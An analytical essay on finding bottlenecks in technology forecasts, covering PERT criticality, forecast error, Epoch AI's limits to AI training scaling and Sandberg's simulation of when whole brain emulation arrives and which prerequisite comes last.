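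The bias can be small or large. Van Slyke simulated a network from an Air Force handbook on PERT and found an average duration of 67, where the PERT method gave 66. He then kept the same optimistic and pessimistic times but assumed that every duration between them was equally likely. The PERT method now gave 72 and the simulation almost 78. Möhring, in *Scheduling under Uncertainty*, writes that real projects often overrun their expected duration and cost, and that neglecting randomness typically leads to such overruns. Overruns also have other causes, including errors in the forecasts, so we can't tell from them how much of the delay comes from the bias.

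At a node where any one prerequisite is enough, using average dates makes the forecast too late instead of too early. If two independent routes both average 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years, the first to succeed arrives in about 2044 on average. When a map contains both kinds of node, using averages causes errors in both directions, so simulating the whole map is safer than guessing which error is larger.

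### How often each branch is last

Uncertainty also makes it harder to say which branch is the bottleneck. Fixed durations determine whether a branch is on the critical path, but when durations are uncertain, different branches may turn out to be critical. Kelley and Walker recognised this problem in 1959 but did not solve it, and described the difficulties as "partly philosophical and partly mathematical".

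Van Slyke solved this by simulating the project many times. In each run, a computer draws a duration for every step from its range of possible values, applies the rules, and records which steps were on the longest path. A step's *criticality index* is its probability of being on that path, estimated by the share of runs in which it was. Van Slyke calculated that 10,000 runs would usually put this estimate within one percentage point of the true value. He expected 10,000 runs of a 200-step network to take between 5 and 20 minutes on a computer of the time, depending on the distributions.

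In the invented emulation project, scanning averaged 14 years and interpretation 18. Suppose these times are now independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. If hardware is early enough to ignore, Clark's formula gives an average of 21.8 years for the emulation, up from 21. Interpretation is last in 76% of cases and scanning in 24%. These percentages are their criticality indices, and integration has an index of 100%.

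The index is also roughly how much sooner, in years, the emulation arrives on average if a step takes one year less. A year saved on scanning brings the emulation forward by a year when scanning is clearly last and by nothing when it isn't, so the average gain is about a quarter of a year. Halving the 10-year scanning step, which made no difference when the durations were fixed, now saves about eight months on average. Work on steps other than the likeliest bottleneck can therefore help, but a year saved on interpretation still brings the emulation forward about three times as much, on average, as a year saved on scanning.

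A step can have a high index even if it isn't on the path with the longest average. Van Slyke gives a small network in which the steps on that path were critical in only 27% of runs, while a step outside it was critical in 72%. This can happen when one step leads into several parallel ones. Each path through the shared step may be slightly shorter on average than the main path, but the step is critical whenever any of them is the longest. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* lists misidentified critical paths among the known faults of PERT, along with completion dates that are too early.

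Detecting receptors could be a step of this kind in a map for emulation, because more than one branch may depend on it. A forecaster who looked only at each branch's average length might underrate this step.

The index seems to depend less on the exact shape of the probability distributions than the date does. When Van Slyke changed the shape of the distributions in the Air Force network, the average duration rose from 67 to almost 78, but the same steps had high indices each time. This result comes from one network with one set of optimistic and pessimistic times, so it isn't strong evidence about networks in general. Sandberg similarly reports which branch comes last in his simulation of brain emulation, published in 2014.

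### When the parts improve at different rates

The cost of many prerequisites falls gradually, and they count as ready once somebody can afford them. If that cost is the sum of several parts, the part that falls most slowly eventually makes up nearly all of it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mapping a piece of brain costs $100 million. Imaging accounts for $90 million of this, and its cost halves every 2 years. Proofreading accounts for the other $10 million, and its cost halves every 10 years.

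| Year | Imaging ($ million) | Proofreading ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Proofreading's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5 | 7.8 | 64% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 97% |
| 30 | 0.003 | 1.25 | 1.25 | More than 99% |

Imaging is the main expense at first, but proofreading overtakes it after about eight years. The total cost falls almost thirteenfold in the first decade, threefold in the second and only about twofold in the third, although neither expense starts to fall more slowly.

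Now suppose the project can go ahead once the map costs $1 million. A forecaster who extended the first decade's trend in the total cost would expect this in year 18. It happens in year 33, and would happen hardly any sooner if imaging were free. Tracking the total was little safer than tracking imaging alone, because imaging made up most of the total for most of the first decade.

The rates in this example are simply assumed. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer a model of why some parts improve more slowly than others. They divide a technology into components, each with its own cost, and add these up to get the total. Changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. Innovation is trial and error:

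1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find its *cluster*, which is the component itself and everything that depends on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for each member of the cluster.
4. Keep the changes if the cluster's total cost has fallen, and otherwise discard them.

Progress slows because improvements become harder to find. If a component stands alone and its new costs are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a draw falls below the present cost c is c, so halving the cost halves the chance of the next improvement. In a cluster of three components, the three new costs must add up to less than the current total. Once that total is low enough, halving it cuts the chance of another improvement to an eighth of what it was.

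After many attempts t, the average total cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ t^(−α), with α = 1/(γd\*)

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and d\* is the *design complexity*, which depends on how the components are connected. If γd\* = 1, the cost halves each time the number of attempts doubles. If γd\* = 3, each doubling cuts the cost by only about 20%, a common figure for real technologies. The number of components affects how long progress takes to settle into this pattern, but not the eventual rate.

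McNerney and colleagues find d\* by taking a minimum and then a maximum, much as a forecaster does on a prerequisite map. The clusters that contain a component are alternative routes to improving it, and changing the smallest offers the best chance of success, so each component gets the size of its smallest cluster. But the total includes every component, so the largest of these sizes, d\*, sets the long-run rate. If six components can each improve in a cluster of two, and the seventh only in a cluster of four, then d\* is 4.

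The number of slow components affects how steady progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven components. In one, four components were equally slow, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, a single component was slower than all the rest, and both its cost and the total stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. A forecaster who fitted a trend to a flat period would predict too late a date, while one whose data ended just after a drop might predict one too early.

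The evidence for the model is thin. McNerney and colleagues show cost histories for coal plants, ethanol, photovoltaic cells and transistors, and fit a power law to each. But they don't calculate the design complexity of any of these technologies, so the data don't test whether the worst-connected component sets the rate. The power-law fits can't show this either, because an earlier model by the economist John Muth also produces power laws with only one component and therefore no bottleneck. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing design complexity with rates of improvement across many technologies, though they note that γ is hard to measure separately.

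*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, a later empirical study, supports the idea that technologies improve more slowly when their components affect one another more. That idea is weaker than the claim that one component holds back the rest.

The model also assumes that engineers choose components at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts, and never change which components depend on which. In practice, engineers who notice a slow component can concentrate on it or redesign the technology so that fewer components depend on it, so the model probably exaggerates how long one component can hold back a technology.

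But the model assumes that trial and error can always find a better version of each component. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this model and related ones for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. That omission is serious for some prerequisites of emulation. Trial and error can make imaging cheaper, but if synaptic strength can't be inferred from the images, researchers first have to discover what else to measure.

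## Finding the bottleneck when every forecast is poor

The rules for combining branches need a date for each branch. A forecaster can extend a measured trend until it reaches the required level, look at how long similar projects took, or ask experts. All three methods give poor dates, but those dates may still show which branch is likely to come last, because two dates can both be badly wrong and still be in the right order.

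### Giving a branch a date

To extend a trend, the forecaster needs the present level L₀, the required level L, and the number of years r in which the trend improves tenfold. If the trend continues, the branch is ready after

r × log₁₀(L/L₀) years.

The computing dates in the 2008 roadmap follow this formula. Sandberg and Bostrom found that processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary computers. A model that tracks only firing and synapses needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and one that adds the electrical state of each cell needs 10²². That is four tenfold increases, which take about 15 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 on the ordinary one. Allowing for rounding, this is why the earliest date in their table moves from 2019 to 2033 for supercomputers and from 2042 to 2068 for ordinary computers.

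A bigger budget shortens the wait in the same way. Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million buys three tenfold steps, which brings the dates forward by about 11 or 19 years. The dates for a mouse are earlier by the same amounts, because a mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human.

The earliest of these dates has already passed. On the supercomputer trend, a million dollars should have bought 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2019. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 analysis by a research institute that tracks trends in computing, gives Nvidia's H100 chip a price of about $30,000 and a speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. A million dollars therefore bought about 3 × 10¹⁶, a thirtieth of the requirement, five years after the forecast date. Epoch AI also estimates that performance per dollar doubles every two years, or grows tenfold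 in 6.6 years, which is close to the slower of the 2008 trends. At that rate, a million dollars will buy the required speed in about 2034. This ignores inflation and the cost of everything except the chips, but it suggests that the supercomputer column was about 15 years too early, and the ordinary-computer column perhaps a little too late.

The required level is also uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a tenfold error in it moves their dates by only about five years, so exact numbers aren't necessary. That is true for computing because it improves quickly. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen tenfold only every 17 or 18 years, so the same error there would move the date by that much.

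The error can be much larger than tenfold. The roadmap assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron for the model that includes each cell's electrical state. Zanichelli and colleagues use five in their "moderately complex" scenario, and find that emulating a human brain would then need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, a data centre that xAI has already built.

The roadmap also gives dates for memory. They are no later than the processing dates at any of the levels that most of its experts thought likely, so on these dates processing is the bottleneck within hardware. But neither table has a date for bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data. Moving data is now the main hardware limit, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies of neural simulations from 2014 and 2020 that had already identified it as a bottleneck. The 2008 tables therefore seem to point to the wrong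 bottleneck even within the best-measured branch, because they leave out bandwidth.

### Branches with no trend

Some branches don't need a trend because they are ready or nearly ready. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a body would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take a few times that. Together these are less than a thousandth of what the brain model needs at any of the likely levels, so the forecaster can drop them from the list of possible bottlenecks.

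Other branches have no record to extend. In 2008 this was true of large brain simulations, because computers had only recently become able to run them and the models differed too much to compare. Sandberg and Bostrom in effect used another branch's trend, by assuming that simulations would grow in step with computing power. Tiny probes that could record from neurons inside a living brain have no performance record because they don't exist yet. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) names them as one of the two most uncertain factors in emulation's future.

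The hardest prerequisite to forecast is a discovery, because it has no present level to extrapolate from. If researchers don't know which feature of preserved tissue reveals a synapse's strength, they could find it next year or never.

For such branches the forecaster has to rely on past projects or experts. Past projects work well when there are plenty of similar ones. Epoch AI, for example, notes that the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build, and that transmission lines typically take about ten. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so forecasters have to use looser comparisons. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), respondents who doubted that emulation would come soon pointed to its track record. One wrote that part of Europe's Human Brain Project had "failed to deliver on their ambitious goals". Such a record is a good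 reason to expect delay, but it helps less in finding the bottleneck, because a project can fail without showing which branch was furthest behind.

Experts can judge any branch, but their errors are hard to measure. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, name herding, shared information and vested interests among the causes of expert bias. They note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They still recommend using experts alongside trends.

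### Why the bottleneck may not be obvious

Alstott claims that bottlenecks can be non-obvious and that we can still find them using noisy forecasts. The abstract of his paper doesn't give the number of technologies in his network, the size of the errors he assumed, or how often the forecasts identified the right bottleneck, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for emulation. But simple calculations show how both claims could be true, and when the second would fail.

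The prerequisite closest to its goal can still be the bottleneck if it improves slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that imaging must become a million times faster and improves tenfold every 4 years, while proofreading must become only a hundred times cheaper but improves tenfold every 17 years. Imaging then needs six tenfold improvements, which take 24 years, and proofreading needs two, which take 34. A forecaster who compared only how much each must improve would wrongly pick imaging as the bottleneck.

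### Why the order is easier than the dates

Suppose that two branches will really arrive 10 years apart, and that the forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 years. The forecasts are in the wrong order only if the errors close the whole 10-year gap. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years, so the chance that the order is right is

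Φ(10/14.1) ≈ 76%.

If the branches are 20 years apart, the chance is 92%, but each date on its own falls within five years of the truth only 38% of the time.

Shared errors affect the order even less. A forecaster who expects too much funding for neuroscience might date every branch 15 years too early without changing their order. For the 10-year gap, if the errors on the two branches have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of ordering them correctly rises from 76% to 84%.

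Finding the bottleneck is harder on a real map, because the forecast for the last branch has to be later than the forecasts for all the other branches, not just one. The next table assumes the same independent 10-year errors, with one branch truly last and all the others arriving together some years before it.

| True gap before the last branch | 2 branches | 5 branches | 10 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
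| 10 years | 76% | 49% | 34% |
| 20 years | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| 30 years | 98% | 95% | 90% |

With ten branches and a 10-year gap, the latest forecast belongs to the true bottleneck only about a third of the time. That beats guessing, which would be right a tenth of the time, but it is a poor basis for spending money on one branch. A shortlist of the three branches with the latest forecasts does better, since it includes the true bottleneck 65% of the time, and about 90% of the time if the gap is 20 years. When several branches are close together, the choice among them also matters less, because speeding up any one of them alone would help little.

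Optimism does more damage when it affects only some branches. Suppose the true bottleneck will arrive 20 years after the only other candidate, but it is poorly understood, so on average forecasters date it 15 years too early and date the other correctly. Their chance of getting the order right falls from 92% to 64%. If they date the bottleneck 25 years too early, the chance is 36%, which is worse than chance guessing.

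This kind of optimism seems likely for emulation. Forecasters can only add up the steps they know about, and poorly understood branches are the most likely to contain steps that nobody has listed, as nobody had listed proofreading in 2008. The optimism is also hard to correct, because adding more forecasters will not help if none of them knows about the missing step.

### How large the errors are

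The 10-year error in these examples is an assumption. To measure real errors, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. From each possible starting year, they extended the trend of the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

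Their basic model is a random walk with drift. The logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock that never wears off. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term in the last bracket, τ, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in estimating the trend, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast covers a longer period than the past record. The measured errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond got a good match after allowing part of one year's shock to carry over into the next.

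They applied the improved version to solar panels, whose cost had fallen about 10% a year over 33 years. By their formula, a forecast of the cost ten years ahead has a typical error of a factor of about 2, and one twenty years ahead a factor of about 3. Dividing the error in the logarithm of the cost by the logarithm's yearly decline converts these into errors in the date. The result is about 7 years for a cost level expected in ten years, and about 12 years for one expected in twenty. An error of 10 years is therefore a reasonable assumption for a technology that has a good record and is one or two decades away.

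Converted to dates, forecast errors also tend to be larger for slow technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies have larger yearly shocks, but the shocks grow less than in proportion to the rate of improvement. By their fitted line, a typical shock equals about ten months of progress for a technology that improves by 50% a year (measured on the logarithm), and about 21 months for one that improves by 2%. For transistors, the same formula as for solar panels gives an error of only about two years in a date ten years away. The branches most likely to be bottlenecks are both slow and many years away, and for both reasons their dates have the largest errors.

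Forecast errors will probably be larger for emulation than for these 53 technologies, all of which were already products with prices and none of which needed a discovery first. Farmer and Lafond also removed the 13 technologies without clear improvement. That makes sense for a study of progress, but a forecaster can't know in advance which branches of emulation will stall. Even among the 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than about 11 years ahead, though there were fewer data at that distance.

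Extending the trend by a second method may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, which says that costs fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. If both methods forecast 2050 for a branch, the forecaster has learned little more than from either one alone.

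### Why the latest forecast is often too late

Using the latest branch forecast as the date for the whole technology often gives a date that is too late, because that forecast is likely to have erred on the late side. If five branches will all be ready in 2050, and each forecast has an independent error of 10 years, the latest of the five forecasts averages 2062.

This only seems to contradict the earlier finding that the latest average date is too early, because the two results are about different kinds of forecast. *Raw* forecasts scatter around the true date. A *calibrated* average has been corrected for that scatter, so the true date scatters around it.

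Suppose that the true dates of five branches are spread around 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and that the errors in the raw forecasts have the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in the raw forecasts is then error. To calibrate them, the forecaster moves each one halfway back towards 2050, so a raw forecast of 2070 becomes 2060.

| | Average year |
|---|---|
| Latest of the five raw forecasts | 2066 |
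| Year in which the last branch really arrives | 2062 |
| Latest of the five calibrated averages | 2058 |

The raw forecast is about five years too late, and the calibrated average is about three years too early. To get the right answer, the forecaster has to calibrate each date, simulate its remaining uncertainty (a standard deviation of about 7 years in this example), and take the latest date in each run.

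Calibration can change the order of the branches only if some forecasts are more reliable than others. Suppose one branch has a raw forecast of 2070 with an error of 20 years, and another has a forecast of 2065 with an error of 5. Calibration moves the first forecast four-fifths of the way back toward 2050, to 2054, but moves the second only to 2062, so the second branch becomes the likelier bottleneck.

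The weak point is the use of 2050 as the arrival date of a typical branch. A forecaster could estimate such a date for solar panels from other energy technologies, but for a kind of probe that nobody has built, it is another guess. Moving a very late forecast towards that guess could hide a real bottleneck.

### A test on the limits to AI training

The method needs testing on a case with a known answer, and the growth of AI training is close to one. Training an AI model means running an enormous calculation on many chips at once. In 2024 the largest of these calculations were growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI asked whether power, chips, data or latency would prevent that rate from continuing until 2030. Latency here means the delays that adding more chips can't remove, because some steps have to wait for others.

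Epoch AI fixed the year at 2030 and estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow, rather than estimating a date for each limit. It measured all four limits in the same unit, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run, and the limit that allows the smallest run is the bottleneck. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
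|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, or the equivalent in images and sound) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Delays within and between groups of chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ would be feasible, just enough for the fourfold trend to continue, and that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips.

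The expected power supply exceeded the expected need by only a small margin. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 27 megawatts, and if the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by 2, and longer runs by 3. The 2030 run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's best guess was that the best-supplied American company could gather 8 gigawatts.

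Epoch AI could be only moderately confident that power would limit training before chips did. The middle of the power range, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 × 10²⁹, and the central estimate for chips is 9 × 10²⁹. At fourfold growth a year, that gap is about one year of growth, while the power range alone covers more than three. If both ranges are 80% intervals and the errors are independent, there is about a three in four chance that power is the lower limit. Power is much more likely to be a lower limit than latency, because the whole latency range lies above the power range. Data could have been the first limit, since its range starts below the one for chips, but Epoch AI had left out text that AI models write to train other models, which could provide a way around a data shortage if it worked.

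Later work from the same institute mostly keeps to this view but doesn't settle it. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, a news report on an April 2025 paper, Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but might run short of power. If the trend at the time continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects growth to continue through the decade and groups chip and energy shortages as one possible cause of a slowdown. It also lists investor sentiment and tight regulation, neither of which was among the four limits of 2024.

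Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, one family of these chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. So none of the limits has stopped growth, but the supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the fourfold a year that Epoch AI projected for training.

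Over six years, growth of fourfold a year produces about 17 times as much as growth of 2.5-fold a year. On Epoch AI's own assumptions, longer training runs and lower-precision arithmetic would account for a factor of 6 of that gap. To make up the remaining factor of about three, the largest runs would have to take a larger share of the world's chips or use them better.

This could mean that chips are more of a bottleneck than Epoch AI expected. But we can't tell from sales figures alone, because a company that can't get power or raise the money also buys fewer chips. Finding finished chips idle for lack of electricity would support the 2024 ranking, and finding sites with power but no chips to install would count against it.

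## A simulation that reports which branch comes last

In his 2014 model, Sandberg simulates the arrival of whole brain emulation 100,000 times, much as Van Slyke simulated projects. The model has only three branches: hardware, scanning, and neuroscience (here, the knowledge needed to turn a scan into a working model). The share of runs in which a branch comes last estimates its criticality index.

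### What the program does in each run

1. Draw a level of detail near level 5 on the roadmap's scale, which includes the electrical state of each cell, with a spread of about one level. This determines how much processing power the emulation needs.
2. Draw a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
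3. Draw a future for computing. The program takes a historical dataset of computing power per dollar, picks the same number of points from it at random, allowing repeats, and fits an S-shaped curve that rises and then levels off.
4. Find the hardware date, when the budget times the computing power per dollar first equals the requirement.
5. Draw a date within the next 30 years when serious research on scanning begins.
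6. Draw a scanning time from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, dropping any minus sign, and add it to the start date.
7. Draw a neuroscience time from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years, and add it to the same start date.
8. Take the latest of the three dates, and record which branch it belongs to.

In an example run with invented numbers, the program draws level 5, which needs 10²² operations per second, and a budget of $50 million. The hardware is ready in 2051, when a dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Serious research starts in 2029. Scanning takes 14 years and is ready in 2043, while neuroscience takes 37 years and is ready in 2066. Emulation therefore arrives in 2066, because neuroscience finishes last.

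Only the computing curve comes from historical data. The level of detail follows the consensus of the experts at the 2007 workshop, and the other inputs are Sandberg's guesses. He treats scanning as an engineering problem that should take about as long as sequencing the human genome, roughly a decade. In the simulation, 16% of the draws for scanning time are negative, and dropping their minus signs raises the average to almost 12 years. About 2% of scanning times exceed 30 years, so scanning is nearly always ready by the mid-2070s and is rarely last when either of the other branches is slow.

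Neuroscience was the hardest branch to estimate because nobody yet knows which past projects it resembles. Sandberg expects this to become clear only when it is too late to help the forecast. He also assumes the problem can be solved. If brains turn out not to be computable, for example, emulation will never arrive, but he sees no way to estimate the chance of that and leaves it out.

In the simulation, the level of detail affects only the hardware date. This is a serious simplification because, according to the roadmap, a model finer than level 5 also makes scanning harder, while a coarser one requires more understanding of the brain. The simulation therefore probably allows too little time for scanning in the detailed runs and for neuroscience in the coarse ones.

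Similarly, the budget in the simulation buys computers but doesn't speed up scanning, although a richer project could buy more microscopes. Sandberg suggests adding a budget for scanning, and a feedback between scanning and neuroscience because progress in each would help the other.

### When emulation arrives, and what it waits for

The median date is 2064. A quarter of the dates fall before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040, so the chance that emulation has been achieved rises from very small to 50% in about 25 years.

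All of these figures leave out the 20% of runs in which hardware never becomes good enough. If we include those runs, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. *Everything and More*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, reports that Sandberg gives emulation a 50% chance by 2064, but omits the condition that emulation arrives at all. It also attributes his estimate to the success of research on connectomes, but the model contains no data about connectomes.

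Hardware comes last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg warns that these shares depend heavily on the model. He says readers should take its predictions with "a great deal of salt" because they mostly combine his own guesses. He recommends using the model to see what different assumptions imply.

He tested one assumption by changing the computing curve. Early versions of the paper used William Nordhaus's 2001 dataset. In version 1.2, he replaced it with Koh and Magee's from 2006 and also tried a pure exponential, which grows at the same rate forever.

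| Computing curve | Runs that never succeed | Median date | Middle half of dates | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, 2006 data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 35% | 8% |
| S-shaped, 2001 data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Exponential | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Most runs | Few runs | Few runs |

The most likely bottleneck seems to switch from neuroscience to hardware when the newer computing data replace the old. Nothing about neuroscience or scanning changes between those two rows, so that result appears to depend on which computing data the forecaster uses.

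Much of this switch arises because the published shares count only successful runs. With the older data, 51% of runs fail because hardware never becomes good enough, so hardware is the bottleneck in those runs too. If we include such failures, hardware is last or never arrives in 67% of all runs with the older data and 65% with the newer, while neuroscience is last in 25% and 28%. The bottleneck is therefore much more similar across the two datasets than the published shares suggest. The main difference is whether slow hardware delays emulation or prevents it.

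The same selection helps explain why the more pessimistic data give an earlier median. Many of the runs with slow hardware never succeed, so they don't enter the median. Across all runs, the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25% with the older data and roughly 30% with the newer. With the older data, it never rises above 49%.

Which count is better depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the world will be like if emulation arrives should count only the successful runs. A funder who wants to know the obstacles to emulation should also count the failed runs if they are believable, which depends on the ceiling built into the S-shaped curve.

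### The ceiling on computing

Robin Hanson objected to this ceiling in an early version of the model, where the cost of computing nearly stopped falling for good by about 2040. He accepted that physics limits computers and that progress could slow. But the runs where emulation never arrives imply that producing a mind through biology would stay cheaper forever than running one on manufactured hardware. He found this very implausible because biological brains seem far from the best possible design. He also complained that the money available to a project never grows in the model, as if economic growth were about to end.

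The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks. An emulation has to calculate what a neuron would do, which may take far more resources than the neuron itself uses. The fact that a brain runs on few resources doesn't prove that an emulation could, although it does suggest that some other artificial mind might.

Hanson's point about cost is stronger. The physical limits that Sandberg cites restrict how many operations a computer can perform per joule of energy or kilogram of matter, but they don't determine how many joules and kilograms people can afford. Version 1.2 concedes that a sufficiently rich civilisation might be able to pay for vast amounts of computing.

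Some of the model's ceilings are too high. For the year 2100, the middle 90% of the curves run from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar. The paper gives a limit of 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram for a computer that stores each bit in a single atom. At the top of the range, one dollar would buy the maximum computing power of three billion tonnes of such computers. At least one curve in twenty is therefore far too optimistic by the end of the century, though others may be too pessimistic.

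The exponential curve in version 1.2 partly answers Hanson. It has no ceiling, so the hardware eventually becomes good enough in every run. But the median moves half a century later, to 2115, because the exponential also gives slower progress before any ceiling matters. Computing improved faster after 2000 than before. An S-shaped curve can bend to follow this speedup, while a single exponential must fit the whole record with one slower rate.

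A cleaner test would keep the recent speed and remove only the ceiling. Sandberg considered joining several exponentials with different rates, but the forecaster then has to choose where one ends and the next begins. A break near the end of the data leaves so few points after it that they could support almost any future rate. He says a faster exponential would make hardware ready earlier, and the date would depend more on scanning and neuroscience, the two branches for which he had no data.

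Version 1.2 doesn't resolve Hanson's complaint about funding, since the budget still lies between $1 million and $1 billion however late the project begins. The fixed range makes little difference over a few decades, because an economy that grows 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold, far longer than computing power per dollar has taken. Over several centuries, though, growth in funding could turn some of the model's failures into successes.

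The model may also use the wrong figure for how much computing emulation requires. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he equates roughly with modelling the proteins in each cell. The roadmap's figure for that level is 10²⁶ operations per second, or 10²⁰ MIPS, which is ten million times less. He may only have mislabelled a unit when describing the results. But if the mistake is in the calculation, the model greatly overestimated the hardware needed and made hardware the bottleneck too often.

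Energy could also delay emulation, but the model leaves it out when it takes the latest of the prerequisites' arrival dates. Sandberg separately projected how much computing a joule will support and combined this with the arrival dates. Most of the emulations needed far more power than a living brain, and some needed more electricity than the world produced at the time. He concludes that energy may well constrain emulation, especially if it arrives early and hardware is the last prerequisite to be met. He also projects that computers would begin to reach the Landauer limit after 2050. This limit is the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat each time it erases a bit, so energy efficiency would then improve more slowly unless engineers built computers that avoid erasing information.

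### How much warning the last branch gives

A planner would want to know which branch comes last even if the date were certain. If hardware is last, researchers can already scan brains and build models from the scans, but they can't afford enough computing to emulate a human brain, so they can emulate smaller animals first. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many years earlier the hardware for several animals would become affordable than the hardware for a human, assuming that the computing requirement is proportional to the number of synapses.

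| Animal | Synapses compared with a human | Years before a human, supercomputer trend | Years before a human, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque monkey | 14% | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Cat | 3% | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 9.6 | 16 |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 11 | 19 |

A working mouse emulation would therefore give one or two decades of warning, and a monkey emulation only a few years. The warning is longer when computing improves slowly, because it takes longer for emulating each larger brain to become affordable.

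A project could shorten this warning by accepting a slow emulation, an option Sandberg's model doesn't include. A human emulation that runs at a tenth of natural speed needs a tenth of the computing power. On these estimates, that is less than a monkey emulation needs at full speed, so the slow human emulation could come first.

If neuroscience comes last, adequate computers and scanners will already exist when somebody makes the missing discovery. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers could then move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating complex ones, using relatively small computers and projects. Society might have little time to consider human emulation before it happened. They expect the same if adequate scanning resolution, image interpretation or neural simulation comes last. Sandberg adds that people may by then have stopped paying attention to the field because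 it had seemed to make no progress for a long time.

This assumes that one discovery works for many species. If the rules for inferring a synapse's strength in a fly also hold in a human, progress could be very fast. If researchers have to work out new rules for each animal, emulated flies and mice would still appear years before emulated humans, so people would have warning if neuroscience came last, much as they would if hardware did.

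If scanning lacks resolution, a new instrument might suddenly fix that. If the microscopes have enough resolution but are too slow, more money can buy more of them. Sandberg and Bostrom think that if scanning capacity or computing power is in short supply, the pace of emulation would depend largely on whoever controls the investment.

### How far computing overshoots

When hardware isn't last, it keeps improving while the project waits for something else. Sandberg measures the resulting *overshoot* as the number of human emulations that $1 million can run at natural speed on the day emulation first becomes possible:

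overshoot = $1 million × (computing power per dollar) / (computing power per emulation)

He chose $1 million because he thinks emulations start to compete economically with human workers at roughly that price.

If hardware comes last, the project can only just afford one emulation, so the overshoot is 1 for a project with a budget of $1 million and 0.001 for one with a budget of $1 billion. In the invented run above, the hardware for an emulation cost $50 million in 2051, but neuroscience wasn't ready until 2066. If computing power per dollar grew tenfold every five years in between, the cost would have fallen a thousandfold, to $50,000. A million dollars would then run 20 emulations in 2066.

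In the most typical half of the simulation's runs, the overshoot is below 1,000, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10¹⁶. The most extreme cases combine a late breakthrough with a brain that needs surprisingly little computing, and Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible they are. They also depend on the steepest curves for computing growth, some of which exceed the physical limits he cites, so the top tenth doesn't deserve much weight.

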